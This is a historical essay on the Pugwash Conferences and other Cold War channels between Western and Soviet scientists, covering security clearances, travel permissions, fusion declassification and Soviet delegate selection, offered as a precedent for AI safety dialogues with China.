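# Cold War weapons scientists, Pugwash and East–West exchange as a precedent for AI dialogues with China

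## What were Pugwash and the other channels between Western and Soviet scientists?

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are private international meetings about nuclear weapons and world security. The first took place in July 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, Canada. Through the rest of the Cold War, the conferences gave American, British and Soviet scientists a regular place to discuss the arms race outside official negotiations. The smaller channels were a Soviet–American study group in the 1960s, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences in the 1980s, and eventually direct work between the laboratories that designed the bombs. Some participants had built nuclear weapons or were advising a government about them, so they knew secrets they could not legally share.

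### Isolation and thaw

Such a meeting could not have taken place ten years earlier. Soviet scientists had active foreign contacts around 1930, lost nearly all of them by 1938, and regained a few during the wartime alliance. In June 1945, hundreds of foreign guests attended the jubilee of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. *Socialist Internationalism and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain* (da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov, 2024) recounts how a Soviet medical delegation's visit to the United States then led to a public scandal over espionage in 1947, and the contacts stopped. Scientists could still apply to attend conferences abroad, but approval took so long that they almost always missed them. *Academic Science and Secrecy in the Late Stalin Period* (Bukharin and Karpyuk, 2020) describes how the state extended secrecy to all kinds of research in the same period.

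After Stalin died in March 1953, contact between Soviet and Western scientists opened up through nuclear physics, the most secret field of all. Soviet nuclear physicists had earned influence with the leadership by building the bomb, and they used it to lobby for foreign exchanges. In Washington, President Eisenhower had seen that classifying everything about atomic energy had not kept the Soviet Union from getting the weapon. In December 1953 he proposed "Atoms for Peace", a plan to share civilian nuclear technology while keeping weapons secret. At the resulting United Nations conference in Geneva in August 1955, the physicist Dmitry Blokhintsev described a nuclear power station he had built in secret only the year before. The Soviet scientists at Geneva were eager to talk, according to Time's *The Brahmins of Redland*, although Westerners were used to Soviet colleagues who kept to themselves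 and feigned ignorance when asked specific questions.

They were also discussing topics their government had cleared. Before Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, lectured to British physicists on controlled nuclear fusion in 1956, he persuaded the Politburo, the top party leadership, to declassify the work. Geneva showed that scientists from secret programmes could meet and speak within limits their states had set. But the discussions there were about reactors, and nobody had yet tried a similar meeting on the arms race.

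### The manifesto

The push for Pugwash came from the British philosopher Bertrand Russell and from Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project, the wartime American atomic bomb programme. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb was about a thousand times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and its fallout landed on a Japanese fishing boat. In *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement* (1998), Rotblat recalls being puzzled by a Japanese scientist's measurements, which showed far more radioactivity on the boat than the "clean" weapon he had described on BBC television would have produced. He concluded that the bomb had an extra stage of uranium fission, and he published the finding although the British government tried to stop him.

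Russell, whom Rotblat kept informed, gave a radio talk on the danger in December 1954 and then began collecting signatures for a joint warning. Albert Einstein signed shortly before his death in April 1955. Russell wanted political balance more than famous names, but he only partly got it. Of the eleven signatories, only Leopold Infeld of Poland came from a communist country, and one Western signatory, the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, was a declared communist. Russell had also invited scientists from the Soviet Union and China, but none of them signed.

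*The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), which Russell read to the press in London on 9 July, warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. The signatories supported a ban on the weapons as a first step, since it would lower tension and ease the fear of surprise attack. They did not think a ban would solve the problem, because both sides would start building the weapons again as soon as war broke out. Even in this sympathetic group, Joliot-Curie added two qualifications in footnotes, and the geneticist Hermann Muller added a third footnote insisting that any disarmament must cover all armaments in a balanced way. The manifesto called on scientists to "assemble in conference" to assess the danger.

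### The first conference

Rotblat had already been planning such a conference with Eugene Rabinowitch, a Russian-born biophysicist who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago. By 1955, as Rotblat recalls in *The Early Days of Pugwash* (2001), they had an agenda but no meeting to use it at. Russell's group planned to meet in New Delhi and had sent out the invitations when the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising of 1956 made travel and politics too uncertain. They then turned to Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born industrialist in Ohio. He had written within days of the manifesto, offering to pay for a conference at his lodge in Pugwash, his birthplace, but they had not taken the offer seriously the year before.

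Twenty-two participants from ten countries met at Pugwash from 7 to 10 July 1957. Seven were American, three Soviet and three Japanese, and Zhou Peiyuan (then spelled Chou Pei-Yuan) came from China. About 70 per cent were physicists, several of whom had worked on the Manhattan Project. Eric Burhop, a physicist who had helped to prepare the meeting, also attended, but the organisers listed him as staff because he was known to be on the far left and Russell feared that his name would do harm.

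Rotblat thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement, but it ended with a unanimous statement, which Pugwash (1957) released to the press the next day. The participants had worked in three committees, on radiation hazards, the control of nuclear weapons and the responsibilities of scientists. They judged the hazard from past bomb tests to be small compared with natural hazards, though worth watching. They expected a general nuclear war to kill hundreds of millions of people outright. They repeated the manifesto's demand for an end to war, but they also argued that trust between the blocs would grow only from small beginnings, so even narrow agreements could matter a great deal. Later Pugwash meetings did much more to build trust gradually than to pursue an end to war.

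### How a meeting worked

The participants agreed to continue and set up a five-member Continuing Committee: Russell, Rotblat and the physicist Cecil Powell from Britain, Rabinowitch from the United States and Dmitri Skobeltzyn from the Soviet Union. Rotblat and Rabinowitch asked American and British colleagues what sort of meeting they wanted. Few wanted large gatherings that passed resolutions addressed to the world. Opinion was split about evenly between medium-sized conferences, where scientists could clarify their own thinking, and small ones aimed at governments and focused on immediate political problems. The committee decided to alternate the two. It rarely held public events, though one in Vienna in September 1958 drew nearly 10,000 people.

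Pugwash had no written constitution in these years, but it consistently barred the press and invited participants to attend in a personal capacity. That description fits the Western participants better than the Soviet ones, whom their Academy selected. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, add that the committee often chose people whom existing participants had recommended by word of mouth. Senior British and American members sought a spread of political views among the Western scientists. Where they could, they included people with ties to the political establishment, who made the group look less partisan and could carry ideas home to officials.

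The scientists hoped to pass their findings to governments quietly, through personal contacts, and Eaton's office also mailed the proceedings, usually several hundred pages, to heads of state or government. Some participants reported more formally. Sachse (2020), in *Patronage Impossible*, cites a report on the 1958 Austrian conference that the East German chemist Günther Rienäcker wrote for the Central Committee of his country's ruling party. The meetings were private in the sense that they were closed to journalists, but a participant would have been unwise to assume that governments would not hear what was said.

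### Eaton's money

Russell and Rotblat had accepted Eaton's help on condition that the scientists' conference stay separate from his other activities, but it never quite did. Eaton paid for the three early conferences held in Canada, in July 1957, March 1958 and August 1959, and his assistant Betty Royon ran much of the administration. At the second conference, she and a colleague processed nearly 1,000 pages of papers and minutes. Eaton attended almost every meeting as a very active guest. He also kept hosting his own gatherings at Pugwash for educators and other intellectuals, and he did little to correct newspapers that confused these with the scientists' conferences.

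His politics made this awkward. Eaton advertised his friendship with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, and on American television in 1958 he likened the FBI to the Gestapo. The Ford Foundation refused the scientists a grant, partly because Pugwash looked too political. According to Sachse, the final provocation was a news agency report of 13 September 1960 that quoted Eaton as saying "his" conference would meet in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. Rabinowitch and two other American organisers, Bentley Glass and Harrison Brown, replied in a public letter that Eaton had neither started the conferences nor decided their content, and that in future he could attend only as a guest.

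The Soviet members of the committee had argued for treating Eaton more gently. They had little to fear, since he was well regarded in Moscow. The Americans had to protect their reputations at home, where many people already assumed that anyone willing to discuss disarmament with Soviet scientists was a communist or a dupe. A US Senate subcommittee still published a hostile study of the conferences in May 1961, though by then senior scientific advisers to the Kennedy administration were taking part.

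### Tracks, clearances and laboratories

Diplomats now classify such meetings by who takes part. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) defines Track I as official talks between governments, Track 1.5 as talks that mix private experts with officials attending in an unofficial capacity, and Track II as talks with no government participants. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term "Track Two diplomacy" in 1981, after Pugwash had begun. By these definitions Pugwash was mostly Track II, but a professor who spends part of the year advising a government on weapons is hard to classify as either an official or a private person.

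Such a professor differed from other academics in holding a security clearance, a government's permission for a named person to see classified information. A clearance brings duties of secrecy and reporting. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Personnel Security* (2022), the order that now governs clearances at the American weapons laboratories, lets clearance holders see classified information only if they need it for their work and have signed a nondisclosure agreement. The order applies to consultants as well as employees. Full access to Restricted Data requires an authorisation known as Q. Restricted Data is the American legal category for information on nuclear weapons design and materials, and it is secret from the moment of its creation unless the government declassifies it.

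The weapons scientists who met across the blocs had different ties to their governments. Former weapons scientists, such as Rotblat, had left the work. Advisory scientists kept a university post and advised the government part-time with a security clearance. Serving scientists worked full-time in weapons programmes. A cleared scientist is anyone who holds a clearance, whether as permanent staff or as a part-time adviser. Many serving scientists worked at weapons laboratories, which design nuclear weapons. The main American laboratories were Los Alamos and Livermore, and their Soviet counterparts were Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, in closed cities that did not appear on maps.

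### The other channels

Pugwash was the broadest channel and became rather crowded after its first years. The others were narrower, and governments were more closely involved in some of them. States appointed the scientists who took part in the 1958 Geneva experts' talks, for example. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* describes a single Western team of Americans, Britons, French and Canadians facing four separate delegations from the Soviet bloc.

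The Soviet–American Disarmament Study Group (the Study Group) narrowed the private conversation to two countries. Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist who had been at the first Pugwash conference, led the American side. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences holds the group's papers under its official name, the *Committee on International Studies of Arms Control (CISAC)*. A later and separate body, the US National Academy of Sciences' Committee on International Security and Arms Control, has the same initials and is the one usually meant by CISAC. According to the National Academies' *CISAC Security Dialogues*, the later committee began when the two governments were not talking to each other about these issues. Physics Today dates its meetings with a Soviet counterpart group from June 1981.

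Direct co-operation between the laboratories came last. *Science Collaboration*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, lists joint proposals from February 1992, just after the Soviet Union dissolved, for work on weapons safety and security, arms reductions, nonproliferation and basic science.

| Channel | Dates | What it was | Track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva experts' talks | 1 July to 21 August 1958 | Government-appointed experts compared methods of detecting nuclear tests | Track I |
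| Study Group | June 1964 to August 1975 | American and Soviet scientists discussed arms control off the record | Track II |
| CISAC | Since 1981 with Soviet, later Russian, scientists; since 1988 with Chinese ones | An academy committee held regular closed talks on security and arms control | Track II |
| Test-site projects | 1986 to 1988 | Private American seismologists, then official teams from both countries, took instruments to the other side's test areas | Track II, then Track I |
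| Lab-to-lab programmes | From 1992 | American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together directly | Technical work with government approval |

### Why the record matters now

AI scientists have taken this history as a model. Senior Western and Chinese researchers met in Beijing in March 2024 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They wrote in their joint statement that scientific and governmental co-ordination had helped to avert nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War. The Western participants were mostly academics, and no secrecy law like those covering weapons research governed what they could say about their work.

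Researchers at the leading AI companies may not keep that freedom. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual work. If a government ran frontier AI development that way, researchers would probably need security clearances. A Western AI scientist who wanted to discuss safety with a colleague in Beijing would then have to ask, much as a Livermore physicist invited to Pugwash did, whether their employer would allow the trip and how much they could legally say there.

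## How could Western scientists with security clearances take part?

Most of the Western weapons scientists who met Soviet colleagues privately had left weapons work or did it part-time. Serving staff from Los Alamos and Livermore rarely took part. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the US agency that owned both laboratories, allowed its people to visit the Soviet bloc, but only under conditions that would have been hard to satisfy for a private meeting about disarmament.

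### Scientists who had left

Rotblat had the most freedom. He had resigned from Los Alamos late in 1944, and when Pugwash began he was teaching physics at a London medical college. Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, had worked on the Manhattan Project in Chicago and turned to biology after the war. Victor Weisskopf, a senior theorist at wartime Los Alamos, was a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The law still required all three to keep their wartime secrets, but they no longer worked for a weapons laboratory that could stop them from attending.

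They could also disagree with the group. The first Pugwash statement was thought to be unanimous, but Szilard (1957) told a correspondent that he had not signed it because he found its call to stop bomb tests somewhat misleading. He still thought the meeting was "a very important experiment".

But Rotblat and Szilard's inside knowledge of bombs dated from the war, and neither could say with authority what London or Washington was planning.

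### Scientists who advised

Advisory scientists knew much more about current policy. Jerome Wiesner, who ran MIT's Research Laboratory of Electronics, attended the second Pugwash conference at Lac Beauport, Quebec, which ended on 11 April 1958. He was also a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), outside scientists who advised Eisenhower on weapons, space and much else. A PSAC roster dated one week after the conference is in a file of Szilard's correspondence from the University of Chicago (1958). Most of the people listed worked for universities, companies or private institutes. One exception was Herbert York, who had run Livermore until that spring and was by then chief scientist of a Pentagon research agency.

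Access to secrets varied a good deal among the five best-known advisers.

| Scientist | Main employer | Access to secrets | Contact with Soviet scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jerome Wiesner | MIT | PSAC member; President Kennedy's science adviser from 1961 | Pugwash conferences, including 1958 and 1960 |
| Paul Doty | Harvard | PSAC member in the 1960s | Pugwash from 1957; led the American side of the Study Group |
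| Wolfgang Panofsky | Stanford | PSAC member in the 1960s | Official technical talks in 1959; later chaired CISAC |
| Jack Ruina | MIT | Directed the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, 1961 to 1963 | Pugwash from 1964, after he had left the Pentagon |
| Richard Garwin | IBM | Consultant to Los Alamos from 1950; PSAC member in the 1960s | Pugwash; later CISAC |

Garwin is the hardest to classify. In 1951, as a young professor spending the summer at Los Alamos, he turned the idea of the hydrogen bomb into a design for the first full-scale test. He kept consulting for the laboratory after he joined IBM, so he knew as much about bombs as many full-time designers did. Doty, by contrast, attended the first Pugwash conference before he joined PSAC (his name is missing from the 1958 roster), and the White House still appointed him later.

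Officials had a reason to put up with these trips, since the contacts scientists made could be useful in government. In a 1987 letter, Wiesner recalled building a good rapport with Soviet scientists at Pugwash and wrote that these contacts had mattered a great deal to him when he worked for Kennedy. The historian Paul Rubinson quotes the letter in a chapter of Kraft and Sachse (2020), *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy*.

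### Where the serving staff were

The seven Americans at the first conference were Doty, Szilard, Weisskopf, Rabinowitch, the geneticist Hermann Muller, the physicist Walter Selove and a Harvard law professor, David Cavers. None was on the staff of a weapons laboratory. Later conferences were larger, and the Pugwash Continuing Committee (1959) counted seventy participants from twenty countries at the Austrian meeting of September 1958. But the Americans whose names recur in the records of these years were still professors, company scientists and government advisers.

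Szilard's own planning shows the same thing. In June 1958 he was organising a private Soviet–American meeting in Moscow with Wiesner and Richard Leghorn, the president of Itek, which made cameras for American spy satellites. Their preliminary list of 23 June has more than twenty typed names, including the physicists Richard Feynman and Eugene Wigner and the Polaroid founder Edwin Land, but nobody from Los Alamos or Livermore.

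Secrecy rules were only part of the reason some weapons scientists stayed away from Pugwash. Rubinson points out in Kraft and Sachse that many scientists built careers in the weapons laboratories because they believed in nuclear deterrence. Some, like the physicist Edward Teller, regarded arms control agreements as appeasement. A Livermore physicist with such views would have had little desire to attend even if the AEC had paid for the trip. The participant lists don't show which absent scientists did not want to go and which expected to be refused permission.

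### The invitation to Teller

Szilard tried to bring in Teller, the most prominent serving weapons scientist. At Lac Beauport he asked Alexander Topchiev, the general secretary of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, whether it might do some good to invite Teller to the Soviet Union for two weeks. Teller, an old friend of Szilard's, had just become director of Livermore and publicly opposed arms limitation of any kind. Szilard thought Teller's picture of Soviet motives was much too simple. He hoped Teller might feel less certain of his position after talking alone with Soviet physicists whose work Teller respected, though he did not expect the visit to change what Teller said in public.

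On 10 June 1958 Szilard had dinner with Teller to find out whether an invitation would help. He learned that Teller's 76-year-old mother had been trying for years to leave Hungary. She could have had a passport, but she would not go without her widowed daughter, and the Hungarian authorities would not let the daughter leave. Szilard described this the next day in a letter to Rem Krassilnikov, the third secretary at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa. He had dropped the invitation for now and wanted to get the two women out, which he thought would relieve the strain he had noticed in Teller's public statements about bomb tests. He asked Krassilnikov how to get a proper introduction to the Hungarian ambassador.

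Less than a week later Hungary executed Imre Nagy, who had led its government during the 1956 uprising. On 23 June Szilard wrote to Krassilnikov again. He thought he could now raise the matter with the Hungarian ambassador in Moscow, but the executions had made him doubt whether it was worth acting at all.

The plan for Teller's visit thus ended before anyone had to ask the AEC about it. Szilard could conduct such private diplomacy because he answered to no security office. With his first letter, he sent a Soviet diplomat a memorandum listing the names, ages and last known Budapest address of the closest relatives of Teller, who directed an American weapons laboratory. A cleared employee who did that would have faced many questions from security officials.

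The Moscow meeting ran into a more ordinary problem, because the government kept needing the same people. The Soviet Academy agreed to host the meeting from 28 July, and the organisers gave the State Department two weeks to raise any "violent objections". But James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories, apparently one of those the organisers had marked as unavailable, was about to lead the American delegation to the Geneva experts' talks on detecting nuclear tests. Szilard wrote in a draft letter to Topchiev that Wiesner might also have to join official talks, and could not then take part in private ones. Szilard also wanted Alvin Weinberg, director of the government's Oak Ridge laboratory, but Weinberg had to attend the United Nations conference on atomic energy in September.

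The University of Chicago would not sponsor the meeting. Its vice-president, R. W. Harrison, was willing to handle a $5,000 grant but not to lend the university's name, because he expected Soviet propagandists to use it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which later supported the Study Group, was more sympathetic.

### Permission to travel

A cleared American who wanted to meet Soviet scientists had to deal with several authorities. The first constraint was the law on information, ahead of any limits on travel. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the category of Restricted Data, and the Act of 1954 kept it. The category covered the use of nuclear materials to produce energy as well as weapons. Passing on such data with intent to injure the United States could carry the death penalty.

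The trip itself also needed approval. When the Atomic Energy Commission discussed conferences in the Soviet Union in 1956, the official reporting on research explained that requests would go through the Division of Security, as with other foreign travel. The test was whether the trip would benefit US atomic energy projects, which was easy to show for a physics conference. About sixty scientists, mostly from the national laboratories, were due at a meeting on high-energy physics in Geneva that June, and a group of American physicists had attended one in Moscow in May. The Federation of American Scientists' newsletter *Soviets Free Nuclear Data* reports that the visitors to Moscow compared Soviet laboratories with their own and noticed that many Soviet delegates seemed to have moved from military work about two years before. An AEC official could see the use of such observations. It would have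 been much harder to show that a week discussing disarmament benefited an American atomic energy project.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) gave a fuller version of its policy in an undated letter to Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA. It had no objection to visits to Soviet-bloc countries by its staff, its contractors' staff and "other persons of interest" if they travelled under controlled arrangements and the United States could reasonably expect a net gain. Officials also had to consider the traveller's family ties abroad and degree of access to weapons information. Anyone planning an extended stay needed the AEC's specific approval. The AEC left the State Department to decide whether an exchange was desirable at all, and promised the CIA full co-operation in any problems that arose.

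By these standards Teller was about the worst candidate in the country. He directed a weapons laboratory, and his mother and sister lived under a government allied to Moscow that could have pressured him by threatening them. A university chemist with a part-time advisory post would have looked far less risky.

Scientists also needed passports to travel, and in the early 1950s the State Department refused them to Americans whose politics it disliked, including the chemist Linus Pauling in 1952. In June 1958 the Supreme Court ruled, in *Kent v. Dulles*, that Congress had not given the Secretary of State power to refuse a passport over a citizen's beliefs and associations. The ruling did not protect foreigners seeking visas to enter the United States. The French scientist Michel Magat was invited to a radiation conference in Vermont in 1958, but American officials delayed his visa until it was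 too late to travel. He suspected that the delay was connected to their decision in 1952 to turn him down for what he called his "pacifist activities". He asked Rabinowitch whether it was proper to hold international conferences in the United States. Pugwash met there in 1961 and did not meet there again until 1970.

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was also cautious about Soviet visitors. In 1956 it decided not to object to visits by Soviet scientists, but not to ask the State Department to favour them either. That September, four Soviet physicists who had attended a congress in Seattle asked to see three AEC laboratories. They cancelled two of the visits themselves and went ahead with the one to Brookhaven, which did no weapons design. According to the letter to Dulles, such guests could see only non-security areas, and only if the Soviet side offered something similar in return.

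### After Oppenheimer

Cleared scientists also knew from Robert Oppenheimer's case that they could lose their clearances. Oppenheimer had directed Los Alamos during the war and afterwards chaired the AEC's main committee of scientific advisers. In 1949 that committee advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In December 1953 the government suspended his clearance, citing his past communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A three-man board heard the case in the spring of 1954, and Teller testified against him. The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the AEC confirmed the result by four votes to one. The FBI had been tapping his telephone and passing what it heard to Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman.

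The government held Oppenheimer's friendships and advice against him, although nobody proved that he had given away a secret. Anyone who went to Pugwash would make Soviet acquaintances and quite possibly argue against a weapon that Washington wanted, so an adviser could obey every rule on Restricted Data and still face questions from a future security board.

The AEC softened its clearance procedures with new rules that took effect on 10 May 1956. Officials could now settle doubts in an informal interview before starting formal proceedings, and boards could judge a person's past associations more realistically. The AEC would not reopen the case of someone already cleared unless it received substantial new derogatory evidence or the person was to be given access to much more sensitive information. The Federation of American Scientists welcomed the changes but warned that much would depend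 on how officials applied them. The rules did not settle whether a week at a conference with Soviet scientists would itself count as new evidence.

It is hard to measure how many people stayed away from Pugwash out of fear. Thirteen of the 66 National Academy of Sciences members who replied to Rabinowitch's survey of American scientists opposed the meetings. They distrusted Soviet intentions or doubted that scientists were fit to discuss disarmament. When Rotblat asked British scientists why they had ignored an earlier questionnaire, 17.5 per cent said they did not want to be involved in anything political, and slightly more said they had mislaid the form. As Rubinson's chapter in Kraft and Sachse describes them, neither survey asked about clearances. The careers of Wiesner and Doty suggest that a well-connected adviser could attend without harm.

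Fear probably had more effect on how advisers argued. Time reported in July 1958 that Oppenheimer's friends and followers had had trouble getting a hearing in Washington until James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, improved their standing. Killian balanced his panels politically and warned members never to let political views influence their scientific judgements. PSAC's scientists favoured arms control talks, but they argued for them in strictly technical terms, as a way to improve American security. Technical arguments also suited conversations with Soviet colleagues, because they kept the discussion on seismographs and inspection posts rather than on whose system was better.

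### Reporting back

Scientists who advised the government usually told officials what they had heard. After Lac Beauport, Wiesner reported to PSAC and the President that a test ban would not endanger American security. After the 1960 Moscow conference, he told the State Department that the Soviet side seemed willing to work with Kennedy. Bernard Feld, the MIT physicist who chaired the American Pugwash group, routinely sent the conference papers to the State Department.

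The State Department also briefed participants. In 1965 the British Foreign Office learned that it did so "discreetly", and that Washington sent no official representative to Pugwash so that it could more easily "disown" an unsatisfactory result. Washington had also considered cutting off funds if the meetings kept producing anti-Western statements. Given such briefings, a Soviet colleague had some reason to assume that a remark to Wiesner would reach the White House.

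The goodwill did not last. In March 1960 George Kistiakowsky, Killian's successor, told Rabinowitch that he was "not at all sure" the conferences were of value. Relations improved under Kennedy and then worsened. In September 1964 Doty and Wiesner cabled from a conference in Czechoslovakia to ask President Johnson for a greeting like the one he had sent earlier that year. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, refused after a State Department official warned him about criticism in Congress, where a Senate subcommittee had portrayed the American participants as dupes.

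The same conference publicised a working group's unanimous opposition to an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force. Llewellyn Thompson, the State Department's senior specialist on the Soviet Union, then told Feld that the meeting had given a one-sided endorsement to Soviet policy. Feld thought the complaint unfair. He believed that talking with some of the most influential scientists in Eastern Europe was worth an occasional small propaganda gain for the other side. Fair or not, the complaint was a problem for scientists whose influence at home depended on official trust.

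### The British practice

British scientists worked under the Official Secrets Act, which made it a crime to disclose official information without authority. After Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Harwell atomic research centre, confessed in 1950 to spying for the Soviet Union, Britain also began to investigate the backgrounds of people in its most sensitive posts. American officials followed the results closely. In April 1956 the US Atomic Energy Commission heard a favourable report on British security from its own surveyor, but one commissioner still wanted the FBI's opinion (Atomic Energy Commission, 1956).

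For years British and American officials suspected Pugwash of speaking for Moscow. By 1963 the Foreign Office was more interested in using it. Before that year's conference in Dubrovnik, it asked Washington who the American delegates were and whether the Americans intended to plant official views in the discussion. The British embassy replied that US officials were "very relaxed" about the meeting, although they hoped the scientists would drop disarmament for something uncontroversial, such as aid to poor countries. In 1965 the Foreign Office agreed with the State Department that a turn towards more science and less politics was overdue, but Pugwash made no major change of that kind.

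Some British organisers had the opposite worry. In 1962, when the committee was considering starting a journal, Wayland Young, who handled publicity, asked whether an American publisher or its British subsidiary would be more open to political pressure than a British firm.

### What a cleared scientist could say

At a meeting, a scientist with a clearance could safely discuss published work, but mailing papers abroad could break the law. In 1956 the Commerce Department required anyone sending unclassified technical material abroad to mark the wrapper with a special code. Violators faced a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. According to the Federation of American Scientists, most scientists had never heard of the rule and were breaking it.

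A scientist could also work things out from public physics, but a clearance made it harder to publish the results. Rotblat had deduced from fallout measurements that the 1954 bomb had an extra uranium stage, and he could publish this because he had never seen the design. A cleared scientist who published the same deduction would have confirmed a secret, even if the calculation used only public information. The AEC took this risk so seriously that in 1950 it had 3,000 copies of *Scientific American* burned because of an article on the hydrogen bomb. The article was by Hans Bethe, a Cornell physicist who advised Los Alamos, and much of the material the AEC objected to had already appeared elsewhere.

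This still left plenty to discuss. Opinions about policy are not Restricted Data, and neither is most of the science of earthquakes, which determines how well a distant instrument can detect an underground explosion. Nine of the first eleven Pugwash conferences dealt with some aspect of a test ban, and much of the discussion was about inspection and verification. Rubinson, in a chapter in Kraft and Sachse, attributes this focus to the scientists' belief that they had something useful to offer on a technical problem. Verification was also a subject that Wiesner could discuss at length without touching on bomb design.

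Scientists could discuss information that was still secret only after the government declassified it. This applied even to the official American delegation to the Geneva experts' talks, which had a fixed agenda. At the Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting #1385* (1958), held on 25 June, six days before the talks opened, the commissioners considered releasing data about test detection that Fisk thought his delegation might need. The Defense Department worried about releasing anything. Someone suggested that the Americans discuss a subject only as far as the Soviet side had already raised it. Fisk also wanted permission to talk about the physics of Argus, a secret series of high-altitude explosions planned for later that summer, if the Soviet experts seemed to know about it already. The commissioners debated sending someone to Geneva with the power to declassify on the spot, then put the matter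 off until they met the military the next day.

### Opening up fusion

Fusion research went through the whole process. Fusion joins light atoms and releases enormous energy, as in a hydrogen bomb. Physicists hoped to control it to generate electricity, but the work had grown out of bomb research, so the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all kept it secret. Each country was trying to hold an extremely hot gas in place with magnetic fields, without knowing how far the others had got.

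The Soviet Union was the first to disclose its fusion research, after Kurchatov obtained the Politburo's consent. According to a retrospective by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2008), he argued that fusion power had a purely peaceful purpose and that international co-operation would help to achieve it. On 25 April 1956 he told about 300 scientists in a lecture at Harwell that Soviet experimenters had passed large electric currents through gases such as deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and reached temperatures near one million degrees. He answered technical questions without hesitation and invited British physicists to visit his institute.

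The lecture was awkward for American scientists, who could not describe similar work of their own. That spring, Donald Hughes, the outgoing chairman of the Federation of American Scientists, told a House subcommittee that people might conclude the Soviet Union understood the value of open science better than the United States did.

On 12 June the Atomic Energy Commission (1956) asked for more study of whether to declassify its own programme, and meanwhile approved an exchange of fusion secrets with Britain. It made its decision on declassification on 25 September, at the Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting No. 1228* (1956). The staff proposed to open basic research but keep secret the technology critical for building a fusion reactor. Harold Vance argued that more scientists could then work on the problem, which would raise the chance of a major discovery. Willard Libby noted that the government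 had published the basic theory of gaseous diffusion, a method of enriching uranium, in 1945, and he believed that this had improved the American process. Strauss answered that the Russians had probably built their own process on the same information.

The commissioners voted three to one for the proposal, with Strauss against. They would go ahead only if Britain accepted the same dividing line. If Britain wanted to release more, the question would come back to the Commission.

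Kurchatov's lecture may have made it easier to win the argument for declassifying American fusion research, but the argument did not come from him. The IAEA traces declassification in many countries to the lecture, and the Americans did take up the question within two months of it. In the September debate, however, the majority of commissioners wanted more people working on a hard problem. Only Strauss brought up the Russians, and he did so to argue for secrecy.

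The field took two more years to open. In 1957 Britain released part of its work in six journal articles, including one by John Lawson on the conditions a reactor must meet to produce as much energy as it uses. In January 1958 Harwell held a press conference to announce results from Zeta, its large fusion machine. John Cockcroft, Harwell's director, told reporters he was "90 per cent certain" that Zeta had achieved controlled fusion, which turned out to be wrong. According to ITER's *Sixty years ago*, the press conference coincided with an article in *Nature* that also carried results from two machines at Los Alamos. Staff still working at a weapons laboratory could thus publish openly once both governments had agreed on the subject. The Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, was still cautious in Parliament that February, and promised only that the Atomic Energy Authority would release unclassified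 information "at appropriate intervals" (Hansard, 1958).

On 30 August Strauss and Cockcroft jointly announced that their countries had declassified their controlled fusion programmes. The United Nations conference opened in Geneva two days later, with about 5,000 delegates, observers and guests and more than 100 papers on fusion. Sixty-five of these were American, fourteen Soviet and nine British. The United States shipped four real fusion devices to Geneva. The three countries discovered that their secret programmes had followed much the same approaches and run into the same difficulties. K. A. Razumova, then a young physicist at Kurchatov's institute, recalls in the IAEA retrospective that her small group had searched the literature for others doing similar work and found none. At Geneva she could discuss a puzzling electrical signal with Lyman Spitzer, the leading American in the field.

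The delegates called this total declassification, but as *Fusion divided* (2024) points out, the governments had released only research on the four main types of magnetic device. The design of hydrogen bombs remained secret.

Teller, the director of Livermore, was at Geneva too. Szilard had given up the idea of sending him to Moscow less than three months earlier, but now Teller was speaking in front of Soviet colleagues about fusion, which his government had just finished declassifying. He told the conference that fusion power might not become economic before the end of the century.

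## How did the Soviet state choose and use its participants?

Soviet scientists could attend Pugwash only if the state picked them, whereas Western scientists who were invited had to find out whether their government would object. The Soviet Academy of Sciences proposed a delegation, the Communist Party leadership approved it, and the delegates left Moscow with written instructions. The historian Fabian Lüscher reconstructed this procedure from the files of the Soviet Pugwash committee for a chapter in Kraft and Sachse.

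### Choosing the delegates

The party took charge before the first conference. In April 1955 Russell sent a draft of his manifesto to the physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn. Skobeltsyn replied in June, after the Presidium of the party's Central Committee (as the Politburo was then called) had approved his response. He was cautiously favourable but wanted to meet and edit the text first. No such meeting took place, which may be why no Soviet scientist signed.

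When Russell's circle held a conference in London that August, a vice-president of the Academy and a deputy foreign minister put together a delegation of four, which the Presidium accepted without objection. For the first Pugwash conference in 1957, the Presidium again approved four delegates: Skobeltsyn, the biophysicist Aleksandr Kuzin, Aleksandr Topchiev, and Vladimir Pavlichenko, who went as Topchiev's translator and aide.

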